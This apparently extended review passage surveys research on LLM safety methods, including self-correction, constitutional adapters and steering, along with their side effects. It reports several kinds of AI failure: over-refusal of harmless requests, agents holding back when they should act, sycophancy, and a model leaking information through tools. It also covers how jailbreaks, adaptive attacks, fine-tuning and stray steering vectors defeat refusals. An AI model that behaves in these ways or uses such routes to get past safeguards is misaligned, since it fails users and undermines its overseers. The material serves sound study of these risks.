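The first revision achieved at least 83% of the total reduction in every model. Perplexity rose sharply in four of them, but fluency ratings from a Llama model hardly changed, so the revised text may have been less predictable but no worse. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran up to ten rounds of self-correction with a version of Zephyr-7B and found that toxicity levelled off within about six.

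Text with a low score can still be harmful. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a narrator punches someone's "child-sized temples" and kicks them. The revision keeps the punch, but the victim now recoils and kicks in panic, and the score falls from 0.975 to 0.001.

The models revised text to be more toxic just as readily. When Lee and colleagues asked for offensive text, toxicity on harmless openings rose from about 0.02 to between 0.60 and 0.88 in one round. The models seem to be following instructions more than making moral judgments. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of whether models are sensitive to moral differences and can use outside feedback.

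Lee and colleagues also measured how the request to revise shifted the models' activations. Adding the average shift while a model wrote its first draft, with no request in the prompt, lowered toxicity more than the request itself did in all six models. Self-correction and activation steering may therefore work in much the same way inside the network. However, the comparison is biased towards steering because it uses the layer and strength with the largest effect and includes no fluency scores for the steered text.

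Rewriting nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen prompts. Zhang and colleagues had each model list 50 warning words from its own output. Whenever one of these words appeared, the model judged whether the text was toxic and rewrote it if so. On 3,000 prompts, none of the rewritten texts counted as toxic. A simpler prompt modelled on that of Ganguli and colleagues, which asked for reasoning before a safe reply, left between 0.07% and 1.25% toxic. DPO on the rewritten text left 8% to 22% toxic, so training captured only part of the benefit.

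Like steering, such rewriting can change the meaning. One demonstration in the prompt turns a complaint that students are lazy into a remark that they may benefit from more motivation and support.

Few studies report how often revision changes text that was already acceptable. *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024) found that self-reflection removed 75.8% of toxic responses and preserved 97.8% of non-toxic ones, though the results depended on the wording of the prompts. At those rates, self-reflection would remove more non-toxic responses than toxic ones if fewer than about 2.8% of responses were toxic. A developer might still accept this, since a toxic response usually does more damage than an unnecessary change.

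### Safety rules and harmful requests

Results from tests of harmful compliance are more mixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, wrote 103 rules for five settings, including children's stories and health advice. About half concern safety. Their 1,500 prompts include 1,000 unsafe ones, which they disguised to make the danger harder to recognise. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other answer scores 0.3 plus 0.7 times the share of the remaining applicable rules it follows, so a safe answer that follows half of them scores 0.65.

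Their method, Align3, requires no training. It has a model reason first about being helpful, then about the safety rules, and finally about all the rules together. Align3 raised Qwen3-14B's average from 51.0% to 62.9%, which could reflect fewer unsafe answers, better compliance with the other rules, or both. GPT-4.1 was the judge here too, but these rules are much closer to real safety policies than those in the main Reflect experiments.

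Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the activation direction associated with refusal, so that the models no longer refused harmful requests. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, critiqued its answers and rewrote them. Harmful answers became much rarer in the two Llama-based models but not in Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5, which often failed to notice the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often recognised the problem but kept the dangerous content and added a warning.

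Removing refusals had also damaged some of the models. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the Llama-based models lost less than a point. Qwen2.5 could still identify many harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so a lack of knowledge about harm does not fully explain its failure to criticise its own answers.

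## Tests under attack and after further training

A method that works on ordinary prompts may fail against a user who tries to defeat it. It may also stop working after a developer further trains or steers the model for an unrelated, harmless purpose. Researchers test for these weaknesses by giving the model harmful requests and counting how many it actually helps with.

### Attack success rates

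In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this share the "harmfulness rate" when they send the requests as written and the "attack success rate" when they add a jailbreak. Other researchers often use "attack success rate" for both.

The attack success rate depends on what counts as help. One of the two measures in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it is nonsense. For *Constitutional Adapters* (2026), Lowet and Kurzeja had a Claude model grade the answers and counted only specific and convincing help. The rate also depends on the number of tries, as toxicity rates do.

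A fixed set of attacks tends to make a defence look safer than it is, because developers can prepare for known attacks, while a real attacker can change approach after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the three defences based on prompting, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests models with fixed attacks, so it treats a good result as evidence of only minimal resilience.

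Adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones against recent commercial models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates almost never worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on three Anthropic models. Anthropic combines several kinds of training, so these rates do not show how much each one contributes.

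### How constitutional adapters work

Lowet and Kurzeja compared prompting, steering and constitutional training on the same models under the same attacks. Their constitutional training produced small add-ons and left the model's own weights unchanged. An operator can attach the add-ons while the model is running and set them to any strength.

Claude Opus 5 wrote the training texts, about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution. About 2,000 were conversations in which an assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma, and the rest were stories about AI characters who behave well. The method came from Kutasov and colleagues' work on teaching Claude the reasons behind its constitution. The documents contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja had first tried training on such requests, but the resulting defences worked poorly against new jailbreaks.

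They also made a control corpus of the same size by nearly the same process. It was based on an invented handbook on careful work, and its documents covered topics such as gardening, travel and home repair, with no ethical content.

One kind of add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. With α as the strength, the model computes with

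W + α·BA

For Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4.7 billion parameters, the adapter had only 213,000. The other kind is a steering vector v with a learned gate:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The learned vector w and number b determine how strongly v acts on each token. If w·h + b is negative, the token's activations stay as they are.

Lowet and Kurzeja trained each add-on twice, once on the constitution corpus (C) and once on the control corpus (K), and then subtracted one result from the other. For the LoRA, this gives

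W + α·(B_C·A_C − B_K·A_K)

Both corpora teach the model to write like a machine-generated advice column or story. The subtraction should cancel most of that shared change and leave what is specific to the constitution. For the gated vector, the researchers took the difference between what the two versions would add to h at each token. They called the results constitutional adapters. They trained the add-ons on the base model and attached them to the assistant version without further training.

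### Results in short and long conversations

The comparison included two prompts, one with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and one with an abridged constitution of about 7,700 tokens. It also included refusal steering, which adds to the model's activations the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over four fixed attacks and over two attacks that adapt during a multi-turn conversation. The figures for trained add-ons are averages of three training runs.

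| Defence | Fixed attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 97% |
| Safety prompt | 13% | 93% |
| Constitution prompt | 12% | 95% |
| Refusal steering | 11% | 90% |
| Constitution, gated vector | 9% | 81% |
| Constitution, LoRA | 3% | 83% |
| Difference, gated vector | 11% | 67% |
| Difference, LoRA | 4% | 67% |

Prompting, refusal steering and the gated vectors were similarly successful against fixed attacks. The LoRAs did better, although Lowet and Kurzeja describe all the defences as similar. In multi-turn attacks, prompting barely helped, while add-ons trained on the constitution lowered attack success by about 15 percentage points and the difference versions by about 30. Two thirds of the multi-turn attacks still succeeded, so an operator could not rely on a constitutional add-on alone.

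Prompting was also less effective than refusal steering and the difference LoRA against an attack that refines a single message over up to 15 tries. The attack succeeded on 44% of requests without a defence, 26% with the safety prompt and 19% with the constitution prompt. Its success rate was below 5% with either of the other two methods.

To test long contexts, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the prompt and the attack. The prompts protected the model less as the filler grew longer, and eventually did worse than no prompt at all, probably because the model attends less to instructions far back in the text. Refusal steering and the constitution-trained add-ons, which act on every token, stayed effective. The test used only one of the fixed attacks, and the instructions appeared only at the start. Repeating them just before each request might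 preserve more of their effect.

The add-ons also changed the model's behaviour when it had simulated tools. In an office scenario, it leaked embarrassing information in 39% of runs without a defence, 21% with the constitution prompt, 8% with refusal steering and between 0.4% and 6% with the difference LoRA. Some of this reduction may come from damage to tool use, because a leak counted only if the model used a tool to carry it out. The gated vector trained on the control corpus, which contained no training in ethics, still cut leaks to between 12% and 20%, and it lowered accuracy on a test of tool use by 33 points. Such damage cannot explain most of the LoRA's effect, since one of its three runs lost only 8 points on that test and still leaked in under 2% of cases.

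### Over-refusal and lost abilities

The difference add-ons and refusal steering raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 percentage points, averaged over two sets of harmless requests. The increase was sharper on XSTest, whose requests sound alarming but are safe. The difference add-ons raised refusals there from 5% to about 25%. The other set, OR-Bench-Hard, left less room for an increase because the untreated model already refused 76% of its requests.

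The cost varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Difference add-on | Run | Multi-turn attack success | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | 5% | 76% |
| Gated vector | 1 | 81% | 16% | 68% |
| | 2 | 65% | 25% | 85% |
| | 3 | 56% | 37% | 95% |
| LoRA | 1 | 73% | 21% | 83% |
| | 2 | 72% | 12% | 81% |
| | 3 | 56% | 40% | 89% |

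The runs that resisted attacks best also refused the most harmless requests, so part of the protection probably comes from refusing more of everything. But refusing more does not guarantee protection. One LoRA trained only on the constitution refused 31% of XSTest prompts and 90% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, yet 81% of multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

The difference add-ons lowered scores for general knowledge and school mathematics by at most about six points, but they reduced coding and tool use more. The share of programming tasks solved dropped from 46% to 38% with the gated vector and to 25% with the LoRA, while tool-use accuracy fell from 78% to about 65% with either. Refusal steering lowered both of these scores by two points or less. Lowet and Kurzeja call the losses from their adapters moderate, but a model that solves little more than half as many programming tasks as before would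 be a poor choice for a coding service.

An operator can lower α to reduce these drawbacks, or raise it only for a user who keeps trying to misuse the model. At every strength tested, the difference LoRA balanced resisting multi-turn attacks with answering harmless requests better than refusal steering did.

These results come from small models. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested models with up to 8 billion parameters from three other families and found somewhat smaller and less consistent effects. They did not test attackers who have access to the adapter, and they did not compare the adapters with training the whole model on the constitution. They expect an adapter to add less to a model that has already had such training.

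### How further training weakens refusals

Training on harmless data can easily damage safety. Add-ons trained on the control corpus raised the success rate of the fixed attacks from 35% to 48% with a LoRA and to 57% with a gated vector. They raised the success rate of the attack that refines its message from 44% to nearly 100%.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that such damage occurs because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared base models with their assistant versions on the text of harmful answers and found that the token probabilities differed most at the start. The assistant version of Llama 2-7B began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

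Training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes the harmful text that the reward model would penalize, so it keeps the ability to write that text, much as GPT-2 kept its toxic neurons after DPO.

A few training updates can remove safety behavior that depends on only a few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the assistant version of Llama 2-7B on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six. This experiment shows how fast refusals can disappear under harmful training, but it doesn't measure how much harmless training weakens them.

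Wang and colleagues found in October 2026 that ordinary harmless data reduces safety comparatively little, and that the loss grows when training turns refusals into answers. They sent harmful requests directly, while Lowet and Kurzeja, who found damage from the control corpus, used jailbreaks. This may explain the apparent conflict, since a weakened refusal may still hold against a plain request. A developer who checks only plain requests after fine-tuning could therefore miss the damage. Screening the training data for harmful content would not solve the problem, because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, the filter will pass harmless examples.

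*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews further evidence, including a theoretical argument that fine-tuning pulls an aligned model back towards what it learned in pretraining. It describes deeper alignment as unsolved, although there are partial remedies. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more resistant to common attacks. They also found that limiting how much fine-tuning changed the first tokens preserved more of the model's safety. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation and reaches a decision before it answers. This spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment, so changing only the opening words should no longer be enough to bypass it. It remains unclear whether this design also survives further training.

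Further training cannot overwrite an adapter or steering vector, because it is separate from the model's weights, and the operator can attach it again afterwards. Lowet and Kurzeja's add-ons worked on assistants that had been trained extensively without them.

### Steering that weakens refusals

Steering can cause the same kind of damage as fine-tuning, because a vector made for one purpose may also disturb the activations that lead to a refusal. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors that a developer might add for good reasons, to make an assistant refuse fewer harmless requests or answer in JSON. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tried 1,000 random directions on each of 100 harmful requests. Neither team used jailbreaks in these tests.

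| Study | Purpose of the vector | Assistant model | Harmful requests that got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | fewer refusals | Llama 3-8B | 2% → 38.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | JSON format | Llama 2-7B | 0% → 11.5% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | none (random) | Llama 3.1-8B | 0% → 4.6% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | none (random) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 3.8% |

In the first row, the vector reduced Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%, while making the model much less safe. The random vectors reduced safety at a strength that hardly affected general knowledge. Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 vectors linked to recognisable concepts, most of which had nothing to do with harm. The average rate was again 4.6%, and 817 of the vectors made the model comply with at least one harmful request.

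Steering can also strengthen refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from traits such as flattery and openness. Without a jailbreak, attack success changed by an average of 2 to 4 points, depending on the model. With simple jailbreaks, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. One of the vectors that made attacks less successful also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

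Li and colleagues trace these changes to overlap between the steering vector and the direction associated with refusal. In five of the six models, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how different vectors affected attack success. But when they removed the overlapping part of each vector, the average effect in those models shrank by only 15% to 25%, so most of the damage has some other immediate cause. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap with the refusal direction in their harmful vectors. The damage may arise partly in the first few tokens of the answer, where Xiong and colleagues found that their vectors changed token probabilities most and where Qi and colleagues had found the effect of safety training.

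The damage may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* uses optimization to search for the harmful part of a vector, instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. Removing that part restored the model's safety with little loss of the vector's intended effect. Xiong and colleagues also had some early success when they included harmful requests in the data used to make the vector.

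None of these studies was designed to reduce toxicity, so the effect of a typical detoxification vector on refusals is still unknown. A developer who uses one on an assistant would have to test the steered model with jailbreaks as well as plain requests, because Li and colleagues found much larger changes under attack.

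## Measured side effects on users, topics and harmless requests

A method that lowers a model's toxicity score can also make the model less useful to people who write in a minority dialect or mention a minority group. Two teams measured this harm in 2021, on models that only continued text. Later researchers looked for it in reward models and assistants. Assistants can also refuse harmless requests, flatter users and give less varied answers.

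### Detoxified models and minority speech

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), and a filter that returned the least toxic of ten continuations. All four relied on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The team then measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means that the model is worse at predicting the text. Some of the tweets were in African American English, and crowdworkers had rewritten these in standard English.

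PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the standard English tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The gap between dialects also grew with steering strength. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on standard English, and the strongest GeDi setting tested raised this ratio to almost 400. Very strong steering damages all text, though. Perplexity was close to infinite at GeDi's default strength, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength in their main perplexity comparison.

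Crowdworkers compared text from four detoxification methods with text from untreated GPT-2, using continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in standard English. They found the text from all four methods less toxic, but more than 80% judged GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. They preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often on African American English prompts as on standard English prompts.

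Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. It lowered the toxicity rate on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17, and filtering the output as well lowered the rate to 0.01.

The damage was measured as loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering created a gap by raising the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also widened an existing gap between tweets in African American English and tweets in white-aligned English, for which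 the unfiltered model's losses were 5.53 and 4.77.

Filtering the training data is not one of the three families, but filtering finished text is an inference-time method. With the output filter, loss rose by similar amounts for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13. This is weak evidence of fairness, because loss hardly responds to output filtering. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

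−ln(ε)/n

If a filter discards 99% of texts about women and nothing else, the system will almost never write about women, yet its loss per token on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046.

### How people judged the high-scoring texts

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations for each set-up, plus extra texts with high Perspective scores. Average human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap grew with the strength of the intervention. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective marked as probably toxic were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

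A fixed classifier can produce this pattern. Suppose it flags 100 texts as toxic, 80 of them correctly. If a remedy removes 75 of the toxic texts and 5 of the harmless ones, 15 of the remaining 20 are harmless. Any further drop in the score would come mostly from removing harmless text.

False alarms also distort comparisons between dialects. When the strictly filtered model continued tweets, its toxicity rate according to Perspective was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters found the continuations about equally toxic, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04. With only 100 texts per group and standard errors about as large as the averages, a modest real difference could have gone unnoticed.

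Raters saw little general damage to the text. The shares of continuations they found comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt differed from the untreated model's by at most 4%. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers noticed more damage, perhaps because they compared two continuations directly and half the prompts were in African American English.

### From a biased label to a suppressed word

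Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labelled comments. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. The names of minority groups are also more common in toxic comments, because many of those comments attack minorities. A classifier trained on this data associates both the dialect and the names with toxicity, and detoxification then steers the model away from them.

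Steering magnifies the reward model's errors. Suppose RAD's reward model scores a harmless dialect word 0.05 lower than its standard equivalent. At a steering strength of α = 10, the word keeps 61% of its probability relative to the equivalent, and at α = 100 it keeps less than 1%. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model has a similar effect.

Biased filtering of pretraining data can also cause harm before developers apply any of these methods. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections.

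Many detoxification methods still learn from Jigsaw's comments, so the mechanism probably still operates. Recent tests do not always check for it. For example, Surana and colleagues name Perspective's false alarms on African American English as a limitation of their 2026 replication of DExperts but did not test the dialect.

### Dialect bias in reward models

The reward models used in preference training also handle dialect badly, even though they learn from raters' comparisons of whole answers rather than from labelled comments. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after a rule-based translation of both prompts and answers into African American English. Accuracy, measured as how often a model gave the better answer the higher score, fell in all 17 after translation. The average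 drop was 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. In one case, a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer that gave the PIN away higher in the translated version.

The reward models also favoured standard English replies to prompts in African American English, so training an assistant with them would push it away from the user's dialect. Part of this may be a penalty for clumsy translation, since speakers of the dialect rated similar translations of social media posts only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On texts written by people, mostly tweets, six reward models favoured the standard English versions, nine favoured the African American English ones, and two showed no significant preference.

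Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of the question while keeping the answer fixed. Eight gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and the favoured dialect changed with the task. These differences matter less for training than they may seem to, because training compares answers to the same question. A reward model that takes 0.4 points off every answer to a question in African American English still ranks those answers in the same order. Mire and colleagues compared scores for different answers, so their results are a better guide to what an assistant would learn.

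### Prejudice that survives human feedback

Training on human feedback can make a model describe a group favorably without removing its prejudice against the group's dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models by giving them texts in African American or standard English and asking about the writers without mentioning race. Several models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English.

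Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). When the prompt named African Americans explicitly, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt used the dialect instead, the average stayed strongly negative, at −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5. They warn that models trained with human feedback have stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison found no significant change. It also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the models are from different generations.

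Newer assistants show the same bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model by having them rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The versions in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap widened when a model rated both versions together. The feedback model in constitutional training also compares two answers, so it might penalise dialect in the same way, though the study did not test this. Training Llama to give both versions equal ratings reduced the bias for some traits, but less reliably in side-by-side comparisons.

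Some dialect gaps exist before safety training. Yang found that nine base models predicted reasoning problems in African American English less well than the same problems in standard English, with an average loss gap of 0.56. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1-8B with an uncensored version. The uncensored version adapted its style more strongly to the user's dialect, and its accuracy on African American English was only 1% lower, so the safeguards may have helped a little. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect underuse its grammar and present stereotypes in a very positive tone.

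### Principles chosen by the public

In constitutional training, bias depends partly on who writes the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles. They trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on principles Anthropic wrote. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and the two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, the model with the public constitution tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

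The bias test, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions in standard English, so it can detect stereotypes about a named group but not prejudice triggered by dialect. The experiment also does not show that public involvement itself reduced the bias. The two constitutions differed in content, and a developer who wrote the same principles might have got the same result.

### Refusals of harmless requests

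*OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful answer when a safe one is possible. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds. They added 200 unsafe questions because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They read every answer and counted partial refusals separately, as when a model objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to do it.

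| Assistant, 2023 | System prompt | Full refusals of safe questions | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | original | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2-70B | none | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | standard | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Mistral without safety instructions rarely refused a safe question, but it also complied with very unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions, and the safe questions it did refuse were mostly about the private details of fictional characters.

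More recent results depend heavily on the test. Lowet and Kurzeja found that Qwen3.5-4B refused few of XSTest's safe questions but most of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether models working as agents correctly chose between taking an action and holding back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Since 51 of the 106 scenarios target excessive caution, the 28.1% rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work.

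A model's refusal rate alone doesn't show whether it refuses the right prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore takes the share of potentially dangerous biology prompts that a model refuses and subtracts the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of the dangerous prompts and 60% of the harmless ones scores 0.30. A model that refuses fewer of both, 50% and 5%, scores 0.45.

Over-refusal can also depend on the identity a user states. Haq and Saldías had Gemma 3 12B complete about 2,200 sentence openings for each of six user profiles. It evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was a Black man, mostly with replies such as a request for the full prompt. When the user stated no identity, it did so 116 times with instructions in African American English and 95 times with instructions in standard English. Leaving out the identity therefore explains the drop from 630 to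 116 better than the dialect does, although Haq and Saldías call it a "dialect jailbreak". Qwen3-VL-8B, the other model in the study, never refused.

### Adjustable strength and trained thresholds

An operator can lower the steering strength in a product where over-caution is a problem, whereas training fixes one balance in the weights for every user. But changing the strength does not correct a biased score. Lowering GeDi's strength narrows the gap between dialects but also removes less toxicity.

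A system prompt can also shift a trained refusal threshold, but Röttger and colleagues found this control imprecise. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt reduced full refusals for every type of safe question, but the model still refused 60% of questions set in a safe context, such as how to beat a partner at checkers. Partial refusals rose for three of the ten types. None of these studies tests whether steering or training causes less over-refusal for the same reduction in harm.

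### Flattery and sameness

Preference training can reward models for agreeing with users, because raters often like agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants. When a user asked for comments on a text and said they liked or disliked it, the assistants adjusted their feedback to match. The team also found in human preference data that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it agreed with the user's views. Some of this sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference optimization is not the only cause.

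Sycophancy remained a problem in 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. That autumn, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these answers as better, so training on such ratings would reinforce the flattery.

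Preference training can also make a model's answers to the same question more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models trained on example answers with models trained by RLHF. The RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar kinds of input, but their answers varied much less. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) found the same loss of variety in newer assistants and attributed part of it to raters' preference for familiar text. Asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so training had not removed the ability to write varied answers.

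Inference-time methods can reduce variety too. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that a safety instruction before the prompt made text much less varied but did little to reduce toxicity. RAD also lowered the number of distinct word pairs when Deng and Raffel applied it strongly to LLaMA 65B.

A dash in the table means that none of the studies discussed here measured the effect, though the effect may still exist. Constitutional training often ends with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so it could have the same side effects as preference training.

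| Side effect | Inference-time detoxification | Preference learning | Constitutional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse handling of African American English | larger rise in perplexity and less relevant text on GPT-2 (Xu and colleagues) | reward models 4 points less accurate (Mire and colleagues) | – |
| Prejudice triggered by dialect | – | no significant change from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 (Hofmann and colleagues) | – |
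| Bias about named groups | perplexity up 4.3 times on minority mentions with PPLM (Xu and colleagues) | more favourable stereotypes in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3 (Hofmann and colleagues) | less bias with public principles than with Anthropic's |
| Over-refusal | higher with safety instructions (Röttger and colleagues) and refusal steering | 30% full or partial refusals for Llama 2 without a system prompt (Röttger and colleagues) | less evasion than RLHF in 2022, more refusals with adapters in 2026 |
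| Sycophancy | – | found in 2023 and 2025 | – |
| Less varied output | found with a safety instruction (*UniDetox*) and strong RAD | found in 2023 and 2025 | – |

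## Running costs and the practice of deployed systems

Preference learning and constitutional training use most of their resources before the model is deployed, while most inference-time methods add delay, memory use or extra tokens to every answer. Which approach uses fewer resources overall therefore depends on how much text the model will generate.

### Costs before the first answer

Constitutional methods replace many human labels with model-written text, but generating that text also costs money. Claude Opus 5 wrote two corpora of about 45 million tokens each for Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional adapters. Filtering and the generator's refusals removed much of the advice material, leaving 1,960 usable conversations from 4,000 scenarios.

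The finished adapters are very small. The difference versions have about 330,000 parameters as a gated vector and 426,000 as a LoRA, less than 0.01% of the model they modify. Training them takes more compute than their size suggests, because every step runs text through the whole model. Each adapter trained on the constitution went through its corpus 16 times, or about 720 million tokens in total.

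Preference-learning algorithms also differ in training time. In the Mistral-7B comparison of training and steering, contrastive perplexity took about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). DPO took 2.33 times as long (or about 3.5 hours), SimPO 3.5 times (about 5 hours) and PPO 4 times (about 6 hours). These ratios depend partly on the software. SimPO should save time because it does not compare the model being trained with the original, but it was slower than DPO, and its code came from a different source.

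The final run can be a small part of the total compute. The same project used an estimated 2,500 GPU-hours for all its experiments and tuning. A developer who reuses known settings could avoid most of that, but settings chosen for one model may work poorly for another.

Training-free methods need tuning too. Saglam and Kalogerias tested 126 combinations of settings for TIDE on GPT-2, using about 100 highly toxic prompts. They then repeated the search with rescaled values for each of the other three models.

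### Delay, memory and tokens

The following measurements come from different hardware, software and text lengths, so they show the overhead each method added in one set-up but cannot be used to rank the methods by speed.

Surana and colleagues timed DExperts on GPT-2 Small. A continuation of up to 20 tokens took 0.2 seconds without steering and 2.0 seconds with it. DExperts runs two helper models of the same size alongside the main model, which should take about three times the computation, so software probably explains much of the tenfold slowdown. All three models must also fit in the GPU's memory, so the team had to limit how many texts it processed at once. Smaller helpers would reduce both computation and memory use. Two helpers, each a tenth the size of the main model, would add only about 20% to the computation.

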